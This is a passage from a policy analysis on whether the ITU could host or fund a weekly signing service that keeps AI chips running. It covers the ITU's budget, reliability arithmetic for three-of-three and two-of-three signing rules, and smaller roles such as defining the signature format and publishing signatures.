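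A second site should be in another country so that no single host country could stop the signature. The second host would have to grant the site the same immunity as the headquarters in Geneva. The ITU has regional offices, but they are small offices that run development projects and aren't ready to guard a key. Renting space in another UN agency's guarded building might be easier, as long as that agency wasn't also a signer.

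### Whether the ITU could afford it

The ITU's budget for 2026 and 2027 is CHF 327.23 million, ITU records show, or about CHF 164 million a year. Most of it comes from governments, and each chooses how many units of CHF 318,000 to pay a year. The smallest class of contribution is a sixteenth of a unit, but a circular from Bogdan-Martin explains that only the least developed countries and others the Council approves may choose the two smallest classes. Governments have chosen just under 356 units in total, worth about CHF 113 million a year. The United States has traditionally chosen 30, which would cost it about CHF 9.5 million a year.

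Before the Doha conference, the Secretary-General asked members what they expected to pay from 2028 to 2031. By the end of 2025 only 42 had replied, and the ITU assumed the others would pay the same as before. Some governments planned to pay less. Members may generally reduce their contribution by up to 15% from one period to the next. A cut of that size by the United States would cost the ITU about CHF 1.4 million a year.

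Governments can also pay late. According to ITU (2026), members and customers owed the ITU CHF 36.6 million at the end of March 2026, which is more than a fifth of a year's budget. The total includes companies' debts and unpaid bills for satellite filings, and it is unclear whether the United States owed any of it. To punish the ITU for refusing to sign, a government could withhold its contribution for about two years before losing its vote.

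The ITU is short of money. It had to cut CHF 6 million, about 2%, from its budget for 2026 and 2027. By spring it had found half by using fewer contractors and travelling less, and it hoped to find the rest through changes to staffing and organisation. It has also paid staff to leave, which left 42 posts vacant. It saved over CHF 11 million in 2025, which the ITU Council reallocated to projects such as new computer systems and further staff departures. One councillor said that these savings came mainly from hiring late and postponing work. Saving money that way would be dangerous for an organisation that had to sign every week.

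In Doha, governments approved a financial plan for 2028 to 2031, but InfoCom's *Η ITU θέτει προτεραιότητες για AI και ανθεκτικά δίκτυα* (2026) reports the approval without amounts. The draft discussed in spring set aside CHF 6 million over four years for investment in computer systems, twice as much as in the previous period, and projected a moderate reduction in staff. Councillors still worried that it gave too little to computer systems and to keeping the ITU running during a disruption. The secretariat had decided not to ask for a larger contributory unit in Doha and planned for any change to take effect from 2032.

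As a rough guess, a signing service might cost about CHF 5 million a year, assuming 15 staff at CHF 200,000 each, plus CHF 2 million for equipment, audits and two guarded sites. That is about 3% of the ITU's budget, which is a lot for an organisation struggling to cut 2%. But if governments shared the cost through their contributions, each unit would rise by about CHF 14,000, or 4.4%, and the United States would pay roughly CHF 420,000 more, which is trivial compared with the cost of the chips.

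The source of the money matters more than the amount. A fee on every running chip would be easy to collect, but the signer would lose income by stopping the chips. Governments could instead pay several years in advance into a fund that the ITU may not use for anything else. The fund would keep the signer working even if a large contributor stopped paying after the signer refused to sign.

### How often a signature would be missing

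If each of the three signers meets 99.9% of its weekly deadlines, and a failure at one does not affect the others, each signer has about a 5% chance of missing at least one of its 52 deadlines in a year (1 − 0.999^52). Three signers have 156 deadlines a year, and under the three-of-three rule any missed deadline stops the chips. The yearly chance of an accidental stop is therefore about 14%, or one every six or seven years on average.

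Under a two-of-three rule, the chips stop only if at least two signers fail in the same week, which lowers the yearly chance of a stoppage to about 0.02%.

| Share of deadlines each signer meets | One signer misses at least one in a year | Accidental stop in a year, three-of-three | Accidental stop in a year, two-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 41% | 79% | 1.5% |
| 99.9% | 5% | 14% | 0.02% |
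| 99.99% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.0002% |

The two-of-three rule is far more dependable but takes away each signer's veto. The signers could try to restore it by agreeing that if one of them publicly refuses, the other two will also withhold their signatures. A late signature would then do no harm, and a deliberate refusal would still stop the chips. But the other two might break the agreement if governments told them to keep signing.

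The figures for the two-of-three rule are also too optimistic, because failures aren't fully independent. A pandemic, a faulty software update or a power cut could affect several signers at once. If two of them were UN agencies in Geneva that rented the same computing centre, one accident there could stop the chips under either rule.

Bringing the risk of an accidental stop under the three-of-three rule down to 1% a year would require each signer to miss no more than about one deadline in 300 years. Nobody could prove such reliability in advance. Even showing with 95% confidence that a signer meets 99.9% of deadlines would take about 58 years of perfect weekly signing. A trial year with no mistakes allowed would be worth doing, but it would mostly catch gross errors.

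Giving access cards to more staff than signing requires could still make a missed deadline much less likely. Suppose signing requires three cardholders, and each is available on a given day nine times out of ten. If only three people have cards, all three will be available 73% of the time. With five cardholders, at least three will be available 99.1% of the time, and with seven, 99.98%. The extra cardholders would give a hostile government more people to bribe or threaten, but it would still need three of them.

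Staff could also prepare the signature on Thursday and publish it only on Sunday, just before the old one expires. That would leave three days to repair a machine or switch to the second site. If a serious warning arrived on Friday, they could destroy the unpublished signature. Anyone who stole it would gain at most one extra week. Preparing the signature early would deal with most equipment failures, but it would not help if officials still disagreed on Sunday evening.

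### Smaller jobs for the ITU

The ITU could help without controlling a key, and writing the signature format would suit it best. Engineers would have to agree on what the weekly message contains, how a chip checks its date and how a signer replaces a key. They would also need an algorithm that future quantum computers can't break, since a chip may stay in use for years. ITU-T worked on a similar problem for the 2019 edition of X.509, which lets a certificate carry a second signature made with a different algorithm. A delay in writing the format would postpone the scheme but couldn't stop any chips. The IETF could also write the format, and American companies might prefer that after the dispute over New IP.

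Publishing the signatures would also be fairly safe. The publisher needs no secret key and can't forge anything, because the chips check every signature themselves. It could do harm only by failing to publish, but other websites, satellites and telephone networks could carry the same short message. The ITU would be useful as one of several publishers, especially for countries with poor connections. It could also confirm each week that all three signatures are valid, so operators could tell a real pause from a fault in their own equipment.

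More ambitiously, the ITU could host a separate board that holds the key. The World Meteorological Organization similarly houses the secretariat of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in Geneva but doesn't decide the panel's findings. The ITU could give the board offices, legal immunity and a payroll, while the board chose its own experts and made its own decisions. Governments could give each board member a single long term.

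Hosting would leave some of the ITU's problems in place. The board would still be in Geneva unless it had its own second site, and ITU members could try to influence it through its budget or by threatening to evict it. The board's agreement with the ITU would need to guarantee several years of funding and a long notice period. It should also exempt the board from hiring freezes like the ITU's in 2026, because a board that couldn't replace a departing cardholder might soon miss a Sunday signing.
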